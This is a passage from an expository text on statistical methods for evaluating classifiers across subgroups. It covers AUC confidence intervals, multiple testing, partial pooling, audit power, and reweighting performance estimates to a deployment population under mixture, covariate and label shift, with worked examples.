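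Evaluators who have the individual scores can avoid this assumption with DeLong's method. For each positive, they compute the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The squared standard error of the AUC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by P, plus the variance of the second set divided by N. The *roctab* command in the statistics program Stata uses this method by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's as an option.

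The bootstrap is slower but works for almost any measure. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, computes the score each time, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The package *pROC* uses the bootstrap for measures such as the area under part of the ROC curve. By default it keeps the numbers of positives and negatives fixed in every draw, which prevents a small subgroup from ending up with no positives.

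If some patients contribute several images, the bootstrap should resample patients instead of images. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* simulated repeated measurements that were strongly correlated within each subject. The ordinary bootstrap treats such measurements as independent, and its 95% intervals contained the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time.

Most methods for calculating confidence intervals are less reliable when the subgroup is very small or the AUC is very high. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated studies with 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUC of 0.9. Common symmetric intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. Intervals calculated on the log-odds scale, log(θ / (1 − θ)), and then converted back contained it about 95% of the time, or slightly more,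 when the classes were the same size. For the subgroup with an AUC of 0.77, this method gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.85.

If a subgroup has only five positives and they all score higher than every negative, its AUC is 1, and the Hanley–McNeil formula, DeLong's method and the bootstrap all give a standard error of zero. This wrongly implies that the AUC is known with certainty, even though it is based on only five positives.

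### The lowest of many estimates

The lowest of many subgroup scores is usually lower than that subgroup's true score, as in the earlier example with 200 equally good subgroups. The size of the gap depends on the number of subgroups and their standard errors. Suppose the true AUC is 0.77 in every subgroup, and each has 40 positives and 400 negatives. If the subgroups don't overlap and the errors follow a bell curve, the typical results are as follows.

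| Number of subgroups | Average lowest AUC | Average gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Dividing a population by language will tend to show a larger performance gap than dividing it by sex, simply because there are more languages and some have few speakers. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six measures of how much performance varies between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest score. All six overstated the true variation in the paper's simulations.

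One of the measures, the variance between groups, has a simple correction. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

so evaluators can subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If the result is negative, they report zero.

Bootstrapping such a measure requires a second correction, because resampling the cases adds noise to what is already in the test set. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. The bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even with the simple correction applied to every draw. Correcting for both sources of noise raised the coverage to over 99%. On real census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that a model's sensitivity differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included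 zero.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 separate subgroups and no true differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the true value. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 subgroups, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors on each side, or from 9 to 14 points in the example. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, which suits a first search whose findings will be checked later.

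Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, because their errors are then related. The Romano–Wolf procedure uses the bootstrap to measure how closely they are related. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, applied it to 158 overlapping subgroups of intensive care patients. The study combined the difference between two models' AUCs and patient mortality in one index, to find subgroups where both were high. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest index, 0.307, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Heart patients of all ages had a lower index, 0.193, and were the only subgroup with both a statistically clear result and enough data.

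### Partial pooling

Stricter tests reduce false alarms but leave the estimates themselves unchanged, so the lowest one is still too low. Partial pooling corrects the estimates by moving each one towards the average of all subgroups. Uncertain estimates move the most. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = average + B × (subgroup's estimate − average)

B = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

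Suppose 20 subgroups have an average AUC of 0.77, and the observed variance between them is 0.0029. With 40 positives and 400 negatives in each subgroup, the squared standard error is about 0.0020. Lum and colleagues' simple correction subtracts this from the observed variance, which leaves an estimated true variance of 0.0009. B is 0.0009 / 0.0029, or 0.31, so the estimate for a subgroup with an AUC of 0.67 moves most of the way to the average, to 0.74. If a much larger subgroup has the same AUC but a standard error of 0.01, its B is 0.9 and its estimate moves only to 0.68.

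The small subgroup's estimate also becomes more precise. Its standard error falls from 0.045 to about 0.025 if the average and the true variance are known exactly. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) cites Gelman, Hill and Yajima to support this approach, because separate estimates tend to exaggerate differences between small groups. The study pools the estimated benefits of a health policy, then selects a subgroup only if its benefit is very likely to exceed a preset threshold.

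More elaborate versions take account of which subgroups are related. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, including 620 women over 80, of whom only six were Hispanic. The method describes each subgroup's score as a sum of effects for sex, age, race or ethnicity and their combinations, with a penalty that keeps poorly supported effects small. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The method was considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups.

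However, pooling can make evaluators understate a serious problem. If the small subgroup's true AUC is 0.67, the pooled estimate will be about 0.74 on average. It makes sense to pool subgroups only if nobody had a reason beforehand to expect one to differ. For example, a hospital should not pool untreated pneumothorax with treated cases, because the absence of a chest drain is a known reason for the model to fail. *Model-based metrics* (2021) also found much narrower intervals with pooling, but points out that pooled estimates are correlated with one another. Evaluators should therefore publish the separate estimates and case numbers alongside the pooled ones.

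### When a clean result only reflects low power

An audit may find no significant gap because there is none, or because the subgroups are too small to reveal one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan studied this problem in *KAISEN* (July 2026), using artificial data on 16 diseases. They divided the patients by 15 properties, such as age, income and housing, and measured the largest gap between any two groups. The gap was the difference in sensitivity or in the share of negatives flagged, whichever was larger.

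For each property, they also calculated the smallest gap that the audit could be expected to detect 80% of the time:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / number of positives in the smallest group)

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.3 is an assumed rate. The smallest age group had about 30 positives, which gives a detectable gap of 0.33.

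| Property | Largest gap | Positives in smallest group | Detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Language | 0.143 | 80 | 0.20 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The average gap for age was 11 points, but the audit found no significant age gap in any of the 16 diseases. Roy and colleagues conclude that this is not evidence of equal performance, because the audit could reliably detect only a gap three times as large. The number of diseases with a significant gap was more closely related to the size of the gap relative to the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect (a rank correlation of 0.78) than to the size of the gap alone (0.56).

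The detectable gap is only a rough guide. By this measure, 12 of the 15 properties had too little data to detect the gaps observed, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps in every disease. The formula is conservative because it treats both groups as if they were the size of the smallest one. If the other language group were much larger, the detectable gap for language would fall from 0.20 to about 0.14, the gap the audit found. The formula also leaves out gaps in the share of negatives flagged, which are easier to detect because negatives are more common.

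Gaps were much harder to detect in groups defined by a combination of properties. When Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had about three positives, and the smallest detectable gap was 1.02. No real gap can be that large, so finding no gap for that group would not have been evidence that none existed.

The same calculation works for the AUC. For a subgroup with 40 positives and 400 negatives, compared with a very large population, the detectable gap is about 2.8 × 0.045, or 13 points. Before claiming that a model performs as well on a subgroup as on everyone else, an evaluator should decide how large a gap would matter, then check that the confidence interval for the difference excludes gaps that large.

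Readers can't make this check if a study reports its results without a measure of variability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 fairness evaluations of hiring algorithms. Only seven gave any measure of variability, and only four gave one for every result. The review covers only hiring, so reporting may be better or worse in other fields.

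### Correct predictions with different scores

Even when a gap is too large to be due to chance, it may not come from a flaw in the model, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 50%. In group A, half the people have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9. In group B, half have a risk of 0.4 and half have a risk of 0.6. The model gives everyone their true risk, so it is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

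In group A, 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives have the higher of the two scores. A random positive therefore outscores a random negative in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and ties with it in 18%. Counting each tie as half gives a within-group AUC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In group B, the same calculation gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True and predicted risks | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
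| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

No model with the same information could do better in group B.

In *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, Stern (2021) derives the AUC of a calibrated model from the distribution of risk in a population. The AUC generally rises as risks become more spread out, but it also depends on the average risk. If risks are spread evenly between 0% and 2%, the AUC is 0.668. If they are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, it is only 0.507, although the range is equally wide. The AUC is higher in the first population because some people there have many times the risk of others, while everyone in the second has nearly the same risk in relative terms.

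### Comparing similar cases in different subgroups

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in their NeurIPS paper *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider the best possible model, which gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs. They ask how subgroups may differ, and whether some third quantity can explain the resulting gap in scores. If it can, the gap disappears among people with the same value of that quantity.

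| Difference between the subgroups | Example | What accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | One group has more complicated illnesses | The inputs |
| The same inputs mean different risks | One group had more exposure to an unrecorded hazard | The predicted risk, if the model knows group membership |
| The base rate differs, but the disease looks the same | An infection is more common in one region | The outcome, if the model ignores group membership |
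| The disease looks different | Symptoms of a heart attack vary between groups | The predicted risk, if the model knows group membership |

In all of these situations, even the best possible model may have different scores on different subgroups. More data would not help, because the gap comes from the subgroups themselves.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose a controlled comparison. The evaluator chooses a control variable, such as the inputs, and weights each person in the test set by the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the subgroup. The weighted population then has the same distribution of the control variable as the subgroup. The evaluator subtracts the weighted population's score from the subgroup's actual score. If the difference is close to zero, the control variable accounts for the gap.

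Suppose a test set contains 200 older and 800 younger patients, with simple or complex illnesses.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 80 (95% correct) | 120 (60% correct) | 74% |
| Younger patients | 720 (95% correct) | 80 (85% correct) | 94% |
| Everyone | 800 (95% correct) | 200 (70% correct) | 90% |

Older patients make up 10% of the simple cases and 60% of the complex ones, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.6. The weighted population has 800 × 0.1 = 80 simple cases and 200 × 0.6 = 120 complex ones, and its accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Accuracy for older patients is 16 points lower than for the whole population. Ten of these points arise because more of their cases are complex, and six remain unexplained.

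The unexplained part looks small partly because the comparison population includes the older patients themselves, who supply most of its complex cases. The result for older patients is 15 points worse than for younger patients weighted to the same mix (74% against 89%). Pfohl and colleagues describe weights for comparing two subgroups directly, but warn that these can become extreme when few people in one subgroup resemble those in the other. Weights based on the whole population are more stable because they never exceed one.

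The researchers tried the method on Californian census records. One model predicted whether people earned over $50,000, and another whether they had public health insurance. The recorded inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same other inputs had different probabilities of having public insurance depending on their group.

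The method depends on several assumptions:

- The data must represent the intended population, and the labels must be right. A controlled comparison can't reveal labelling errors such as those from the undertesting that Chang and colleagues describe.
- The evaluator must choose a control variable that suits the way the subgroups differ, which takes knowledge of the subject.
- The subgroups must overlap. If every older patient had a complex illness and every younger patient a simple one, the weighted population would consist only of older patients. The unexplained gap would be zero, whatever the model did.
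- The model must be close to the best possible one. Suppose it gets 70% of complex cases right at every age, but only because the developers had few complex cases to train on. The comparison would attribute the whole gap to complexity, although better training could reduce it.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using the controlled comparison alongside plain subgroup results. That seems right, because a gap explained by the inputs may still be avoidable.

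### Why a low score matters whatever its cause

People in group B can still reasonably object that the model serves them badly. At a threshold of 0.5, it makes the wrong decision for 40% of them, compared with 10% of group A. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 30%, the model spares half of group A an unnecessary or low-value treatment but recommends treatment for everyone in group B. Group B therefore gains nothing from the model at that threshold, even though every predicted risk is correct.

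Herlihy and colleagues use the term "quality-of-service harm" for systems that work less well for some social groups than for others. They examine it in commercial speech recognition by comparing error rates for Black and White men and women. Frequent transcription errors cause a speaker the same trouble whether they result from poor training data or from recordings that are harder to transcribe. The factor that explains a gap can also be the result of another injustice. For example, if a group has more complex illnesses because it has had worse access to care, controlling for complexity removes the effect of that disadvantage from the comparison.

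The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Retraining on the same inputs won't help group B, so if the hospital has no more informative test, it may rely on doctors' judgement for those patients.

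## Estimating performance for a known deployment population

Evaluators who have measured a model in each subgroup can combine the results into an estimate for a population with a different mix. They first have to say which population they mean. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, observe that researchers rarely treat the AUC as specific to a population. Once the population is clear, the estimate takes four steps:

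1. Estimate the deployment mix, for example by counting how many of a hospital's last 400 patients belong to each subgroup.
2. Measure the model's performance in each subgroup of the test set. For the AUC, this includes the between-group AUCs and each subgroup's base rate.
3. Combine the results with weights from the deployment mix (shares of cases for accuracy, shares of positive-negative pairs for the AUC).
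4. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the subgroup results and the mix.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on models that classify photographs of faces as male or female. One type of model was 97.5% accurate on sharp images and 91% accurate on blurry ones. Only 1% of the validation images were blurry, so its accuracy there was 97.4%. The researchers then made a test set with 30% blurry images. The weighted average is 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91%, or about 95.6%, which matched the true accuracy. Their estimates from the validation set were off by 0.16 percentage points on average, compared with 1.74 points for the unadjusted accuracy. This was an easy case because the researchers created the shift themselves by changing the share of blurry images.

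### A worked example with the AUC

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of people from groups A and B. The base rate is 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B, and the within-group AUCs are 0.94 and 0.77. A random positive from group A outscores a random negative from group B with probability 0.97, and a random positive from group B outscores a random negative from group A with probability 0.55. At the hospital that plans to use the model, only 10% of patients come from group A.

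Of 1,000 patients at this hospital, 100 would be in group A (40 positives and 60 negatives) and 900 in group B (90 positives and 810 negatives), for a total of 130 positives and 870 negatives. The share of pairs in which both patients come from B is therefore 90/130 × 810/870, or 0.64. The same calculation gives the other weights.

| Positive from | Negative from | AUC | Weight at 50/50 | Weight at 10/90 |
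|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| A | B | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| B | A | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| B | B | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| **Overall AUC** | | | **0.90** | **0.82** |

The overall AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.82, although nothing has changed within either group. It falls because most pairs at the hospital consist of two people from group B, whom the model ranks less accurately.

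Averaging the two within-group AUCs by group share underestimates the AUC at the hospital. The average is 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.79, which is 0.03 too low because it leaves out the mixed pairs. These make up a third of all pairs at the hospital and are mostly easy to rank. Evaluators can catch this mistake by first applying their formula to the test mix. The correct formula reproduces the AUC of 0.90 that they measured on the test set, while the simple average gives about 0.86.

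Developers often add positive cases to a test set to measure sensitivity more precisely. This makes the base rates in the test set too high, so the evaluator has to replace them with each group's rate in the deployment population before calculating the weights.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose the test set has 1,000 people from each group, and 40 of the hospital's last 400 patients were in group A. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives standard errors of 0.009 for the AUC within group A and 0.028 for the AUC within group B. The standard errors for the between-group AUCs are 0.006 when the positive comes from A and 0.032 when the positive comes from B.

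The four AUCs share some of the same people, so their errors are related. In the worst case all four errors point in the same direction, and the standard error of the weighted average is the weighted average of the standard errors, or 0.022. The hospital's estimate of its mix has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Each extra point of group A raises the overall AUC by about 0.004, so the mix adds an error of about 0.006. Errors in the base rates add about 0.004. Combining these independent errors gives

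√(0.022² + 0.006² + 0.004²) = 0.023

The 95% confidence interval for the hospital's AUC is therefore about 0.78 to 0.87. Most of this uncertainty comes from group B, which has only 100 positives in the test set. Counting more of the hospital's patients would barely narrow the interval, but adding more positives from group B to the test set would.

The bootstrap does all of this at once and accounts for the related errors. In each repetition, the evaluator resamples the 400 recent patients and, within each group, the test cases, then recalculates the base rates, the mix, the four AUCs and the overall AUC. Resampling only the test cases treats the mix as exact and makes the interval too narrow.

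### Weighting individual cases

Weighting each test case gives the same estimate. A case's weight is its group's share at deployment divided by its group's share of the test set, so people in A get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and people in B get 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weight of a pair is the product of its two weights:

weighted AUC = Σ w_i w_j × (1 if positive i outscores negative j, ½ if they tie, 0 otherwise) / Σ w_i w_j

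Both sums run over every pair of a positive i and a negative j. This again gives 0.82.

The advantage of case weights is that they don't require a short list of subgroups. Each case can have its own weight, according to how much likelier such a case is at deployment than in the test set. Evaluators can estimate these weights without any labels from the deployment population:

1. Pool the test cases with a sample of deployment cases.
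2. Train a separate model to predict, from a case's features, the probability p that it came from the test set.
3. Give each test case the weight (1 − p) / p.

A test case with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. The sizes of the two samples scale all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out when the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights.

With many features, such weights become unstable. They may also reflect differences unrelated to the model's performance, such as a new image format. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend weighting by a few properties that a person judges relevant. They tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one dataset to estimate accuracy on a more varied one. Across eight models, the estimates were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points with hand-picked properties, 5.5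 points with weights from all features, and 6.2 points with no weighting. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, weights from all features did slightly better, with an error of 0.03 points compared with 0.12 for hand-picked properties.

Weighting by hand-picked properties works only if they include the ones that matter. In a harder test by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the target examples were sentence pairs in which one sentence reuses words from the other. Weighting by word overlap alone gave an average error of 16.9 points. Adding three more properties reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the feature-based weights as a fifth reduced it to 0.6.

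### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes an estimate depend heavily on the cases with large weights. Take the earlier test set of 900 easy and 100 hard cases, and suppose that 90% of deployment cases are hard. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, and each hard case gets 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

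The weights add up to 900/9 + 100 × 9 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 900/81 + 100 × 81, or about 8,111. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 8,111, or about 123. The 1,000 test cases give an estimate about as precise as 123 random cases from the deployment population would.

With the earlier accuracies of 95% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, the estimate for deployment is 72.5%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 81%. Using 1,000 random deployment cases instead would narrow the interval to about 70% to 75%.

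Labelling another 900 easy cases would leave the effective sample size at 123, while labelling another 100 hard cases would double it to 246. Evaluators who know the deployment mix before they build a test set should therefore collect most of their cases from the subgroups that will be common in that mix.

Some evaluators cap large weights to make the estimate more stable. In this example, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size only from 123 to 143. It also shifts the estimated accuracy from 72.5% to 74.2%, because the capped weights no longer match the deployment mix.

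For the AUC, it makes sense to calculate the effective sample size separately for positives and negatives. In the example with groups A and B, when the test set is weighted to match the hospital's mix, the effective sample size is about 199 for the 500 positives and about 1,030 for the 1,500 negatives.

### Estimating error without labels from the target population

Medical researchers often have features but no outcomes for the population they care about. A survey may record people's age and smoking history, for example, but not who later develops lung cancer. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, identify two conditions under which researchers can still estimate a model's error there:

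- People with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in the source population, which has labels, and in the target population, which doesn't.
- Every combination of features that occurs in the target population can also occur in the source population.

Differences between the two populations then matter only if they involve a "prediction error modifier", a feature associated with the size of a model's errors.

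In their simulation, outcomes were harder to predict for people with high values of a feature, who were more common in the target population. The model's mean squared error was 22.5 in the source population and 45.8 in the target population. Weighting the source cases gave an average estimate of 45.8 for the target error. They also tested a model that wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship. Its error was 34.5 in the source population and 66.3 in the target population. The weighted estimate was again correct, so the method can measure a model's error even when the model is wrong about the relationship.

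Weighting is only one way to use the source labels. Another is to train an outcome model, which predicts how large the evaluated model's error will be for a case with given features. Researchers then average its predictions over the target cases. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combined the two approaches in a "doubly robust" estimator:

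estimate = average of h over the target cases + weighted average of (L − h) over the source cases

Here h is the error the outcome model predicts for a case, and L is the error the evaluated model actually made. If the outcome model is right, L − h averages zero for every kind of case, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term cancels the outcome model's mistakes, apart from chance error.

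In the example with easy and hard cases, the true error rate at deployment is 27.5%. Suppose a faulty outcome model predicts errors in 20% of hard cases instead of 30%, and faulty weights correspond to a 50/50 mix of easy and hard cases instead of 10/90.

| | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Faulty outcome model | 18.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
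| Faulty weights | 27.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Both faulty | 18.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% |

In simulations by Morrison and colleagues, the doubly robust estimate was likewise biased only if both parts were wrong. With flexible models for both parts, its bias was about 1%, compared with 12% for the unadjusted estimate.

### Transporting the AUC

*Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) developed three corresponding estimators for the AUC. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extended them to labelled data from several studies.

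The weighting estimator is the weighted AUC given above. The outcome-model estimator uses pairs of target cases, whose labels nobody knows. Let m_i be the estimated probability that case i is positive, given its features. The probability that i is positive and j is negative is then m_i (1 − m_j), and the estimator uses this as the weight of the pair:

outcome-model AUC = Σ m_i (1 − m_j) × (1 if i outscores j, 0 otherwise) / Σ m_i (1 − m_j)

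The probabilities m should come from a model fitted to the source labels for this purpose. If evaluators instead used the predictions of the model under test, they would be assuming that those predictions are correct.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the weighted count of correctly ordered pairs among the labelled source cases. It adds the outcome model's expected count for the target cases and subtracts the model's expected count for the weighted source cases. It then divides the result by the total number of pairs, calculated in the same way.

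Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues applied these estimators to a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The labelled data came from two large screening trials, and the target population was everyone in the United States who met the entry criteria of one of them, the National Lung Screening Trial. A national health survey, NHANES, supplied the features of 219 such people, who represented about 8.5 million. Standard errors are in brackets.

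| | Trial participants | US target population (doubly robust) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.700 (0.006) | 0.689 (0.016) |
| Sensitivity | 61% (1%) | 84% (3%) |
| Specificity | 67% (3%) | 41% (5%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9.7% (0.3%) | 11.1% (0.8%) |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.054 (0.001) | 0.082 (0.005) |

The AUC hardly changed, but specificity fell by 26 percentage points and sensitivity rose by 23. The threshold was the same in both populations, but people in the survey had smoked for longer on average, so more of them probably had predicted risks above the threshold. A health service that looked only at the AUC would have greatly underestimated the number of false alarms.

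The weighting and outcome-model estimates of the AUC were 0.680 and 0.704. The researchers take the similarity of the three results as a sign that the choice of method mattered little. But all three rely on the assumption that trial participants and other people with the same features have the same risk, so their agreement is not evidence that it holds.

Morrison and colleagues found a similar increase in the Brier score when they transported a lung cancer model to the US population. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust method and 0.0049 for the outcome model alone. The outcome model gave the most precise estimate, but that estimate can be wrong if the model's predictions are wrong. Because the survey participants' lung cancer outcomes were unknown, the researchers also divided the trial data into an artificial source and target. In the artificial target,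 all three estimates were close to the score calculated from the true outcomes.

*Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts these methods to health records where doctors have labelled only a small part of the source data. To estimate AUCs, it also uses the unlabelled source records, which makes the weights more reliable.

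*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with source data that have labels only for selected cases. For instance, a bank observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted. Its estimator divides each labelled case's weight by the estimated probability that such a case would have a label. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) obtains the AUC's standard error from a direct estimator of the AUC, which avoids having to model errors in the whole ROC curve.

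### Mixture shift, covariate shift and label shift

Each method depends on an assumption about what stays the same between the test set and deployment.

| Assumption | What stays the same | What may change | Example of what breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture shift | The joint distribution of scores and labels in each subgroup | The subgroups' shares | Hard cases at deployment are harder than those in the test set |
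| Covariate shift | The probability of a positive label, given the features | How common each combination of features is | An unrecorded hazard is more common at deployment |
| Label shift | The distribution of features among positives and among negatives | The base rate | Patients come to the clinic at an earlier stage of the disease |

Covariate shift and label shift are both special cases of mixture shift. Mixture shift is covariate shift when every combination of features is its own subgroup, and label shift when the only subgroups are positives and negatives.

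The choice of assumption determines which scores can change. Under label shift, sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay the same, while predictive values and calibration change with the base rate. Under covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, but its AUC usually changes because the spread of risks changes.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) suggests choosing between these assumptions by asking whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Diagnostic models often predict a disease from its effects, such as symptoms. Label shift is plausible here, because a new clinic may have more cases of the disease, but the disease may produce the same symptoms. Covariate shift is plausible for prognostic models, which often predict an outcome from its causes, such as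 age and cholesterol. A new population may be older, but people with the same age and cholesterol level may have the same risk.

If this is right, AUCs should vary more between studies of prognostic models than between studies of diagnostic ones. Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and he acknowledges that many diagnostic models also use causes of disease, such as age.

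*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter when researchers know only the new base rate. Its artificial example is a yes-or-no genetic marker for Alzheimer's disease. The base rate is 10.9% in the original population and 17.6% in the new one.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 69.0% | 80.4% | 30.0% |
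| New population, if predictive values stay the same | 74.1% | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| New population, if sensitivity and specificity stay the same | 69.0% | 80.4% | 42.9% |
| New population, true values | 68.2% | 78.2% | 40.0% |

For a binary marker, assuming that the predictive values stay the same means assuming covariate shift, and assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same means assuming label shift. Neither assumption holds in this example, because the marker and the other causes of the disease all became more common. Label shift is closer to the truth here, but covariate shift could be closer under a different combination of changes.

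Many medical models use both causes and effects of a disease as features. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that uses demographic features and symptoms. The disease doesn't cause a person's age, and symptoms don't cause the disease, so neither standard assumption fits. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, "group-label shift". Within each group, the distribution of the remaining features stays the same among positives and among negatives, but the groups' shares of the population and their base rates can both change.

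Under this assumption, every within-group and between-group AUC stays the same, so evaluators only have to recalculate the weights. If group B's base rate at the hospital is 0.05 instead of 0.1, for example, the overall AUC is 0.86 instead of 0.82, because a larger share of the positives come from group A. Finding the new base rates is harder. Disease registries may supply them, and Cheng and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the change from unlabelled data.

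### What evaluators can check without labels

Under mixture shift, the distribution of scores within each subgroup should be the same in the test set and at deployment. Evaluators can compare these distributions as soon as the model has scored some deployment cases. If group B's scores are higher at the hospital than in the test set by more than chance can explain, the mixture shift assumption is wrong. Even if the scores match, the assumption may be wrong, because the same scores could correspond to different risks at deployment.

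Label shift also makes a prediction about unlabelled data. The share of cases that a model flags must equal sensitivity times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of negatives. Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If it flags 27% of patients at a new clinic, the base rate there is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. If it flags only 15%, the formula gives a negative base rate. If there were enough patients to rule out chance, this would show that the label shift assumption is wrong.

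For covariate shift, evaluators can check whether the weighted test set has the same average age, smoking history and other features as the deployment population. This tests the weights, but not the assumption that people with the same features have the same risk in both populations. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues call that assumption untestable without outcomes from the deployment population, and recommend checking how much the results change if it is false.

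One way to adjust predicted risks to a known base rate is to multiply everyone's odds of a positive outcome by the same factor. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient have risks of 10% and 40%, so the expected base rate is 25%, but the actual rate in a registry is 35%. Multiplying the odds by about 1.75 raises the risks to 16% and 54%, which average 35%. The evaluator can then recalculate the AUC or the sensitivity with these risks. This method assumes that the same factor applies to everyone.

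Labels from several earlier populations provide indirect evidence about performance at deployment. Van Amsterdam points out that a stable AUC is more reassuring if calibration changed between those populations. If both stayed the same, the populations may have been too similar to test the model.

### Subgroups missing from the test set

Weighting cannot help if the test set has no cases from a subgroup that occurs at deployment. The weight would be the subgroup's deployment share divided by its test-set share, which is zero. Software usually spreads the missing weight over the other subgroups and returns a normal-looking estimate.

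Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every subgroup in the test set, but 20% of deployment cases belong to a subgroup that the test set lacks. Weighting gives 90% for the whole population. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.8 × 90% = 72%, if the model gets every case in the missing subgroup wrong, to 72% + 20% = 92%, if it gets them all right.

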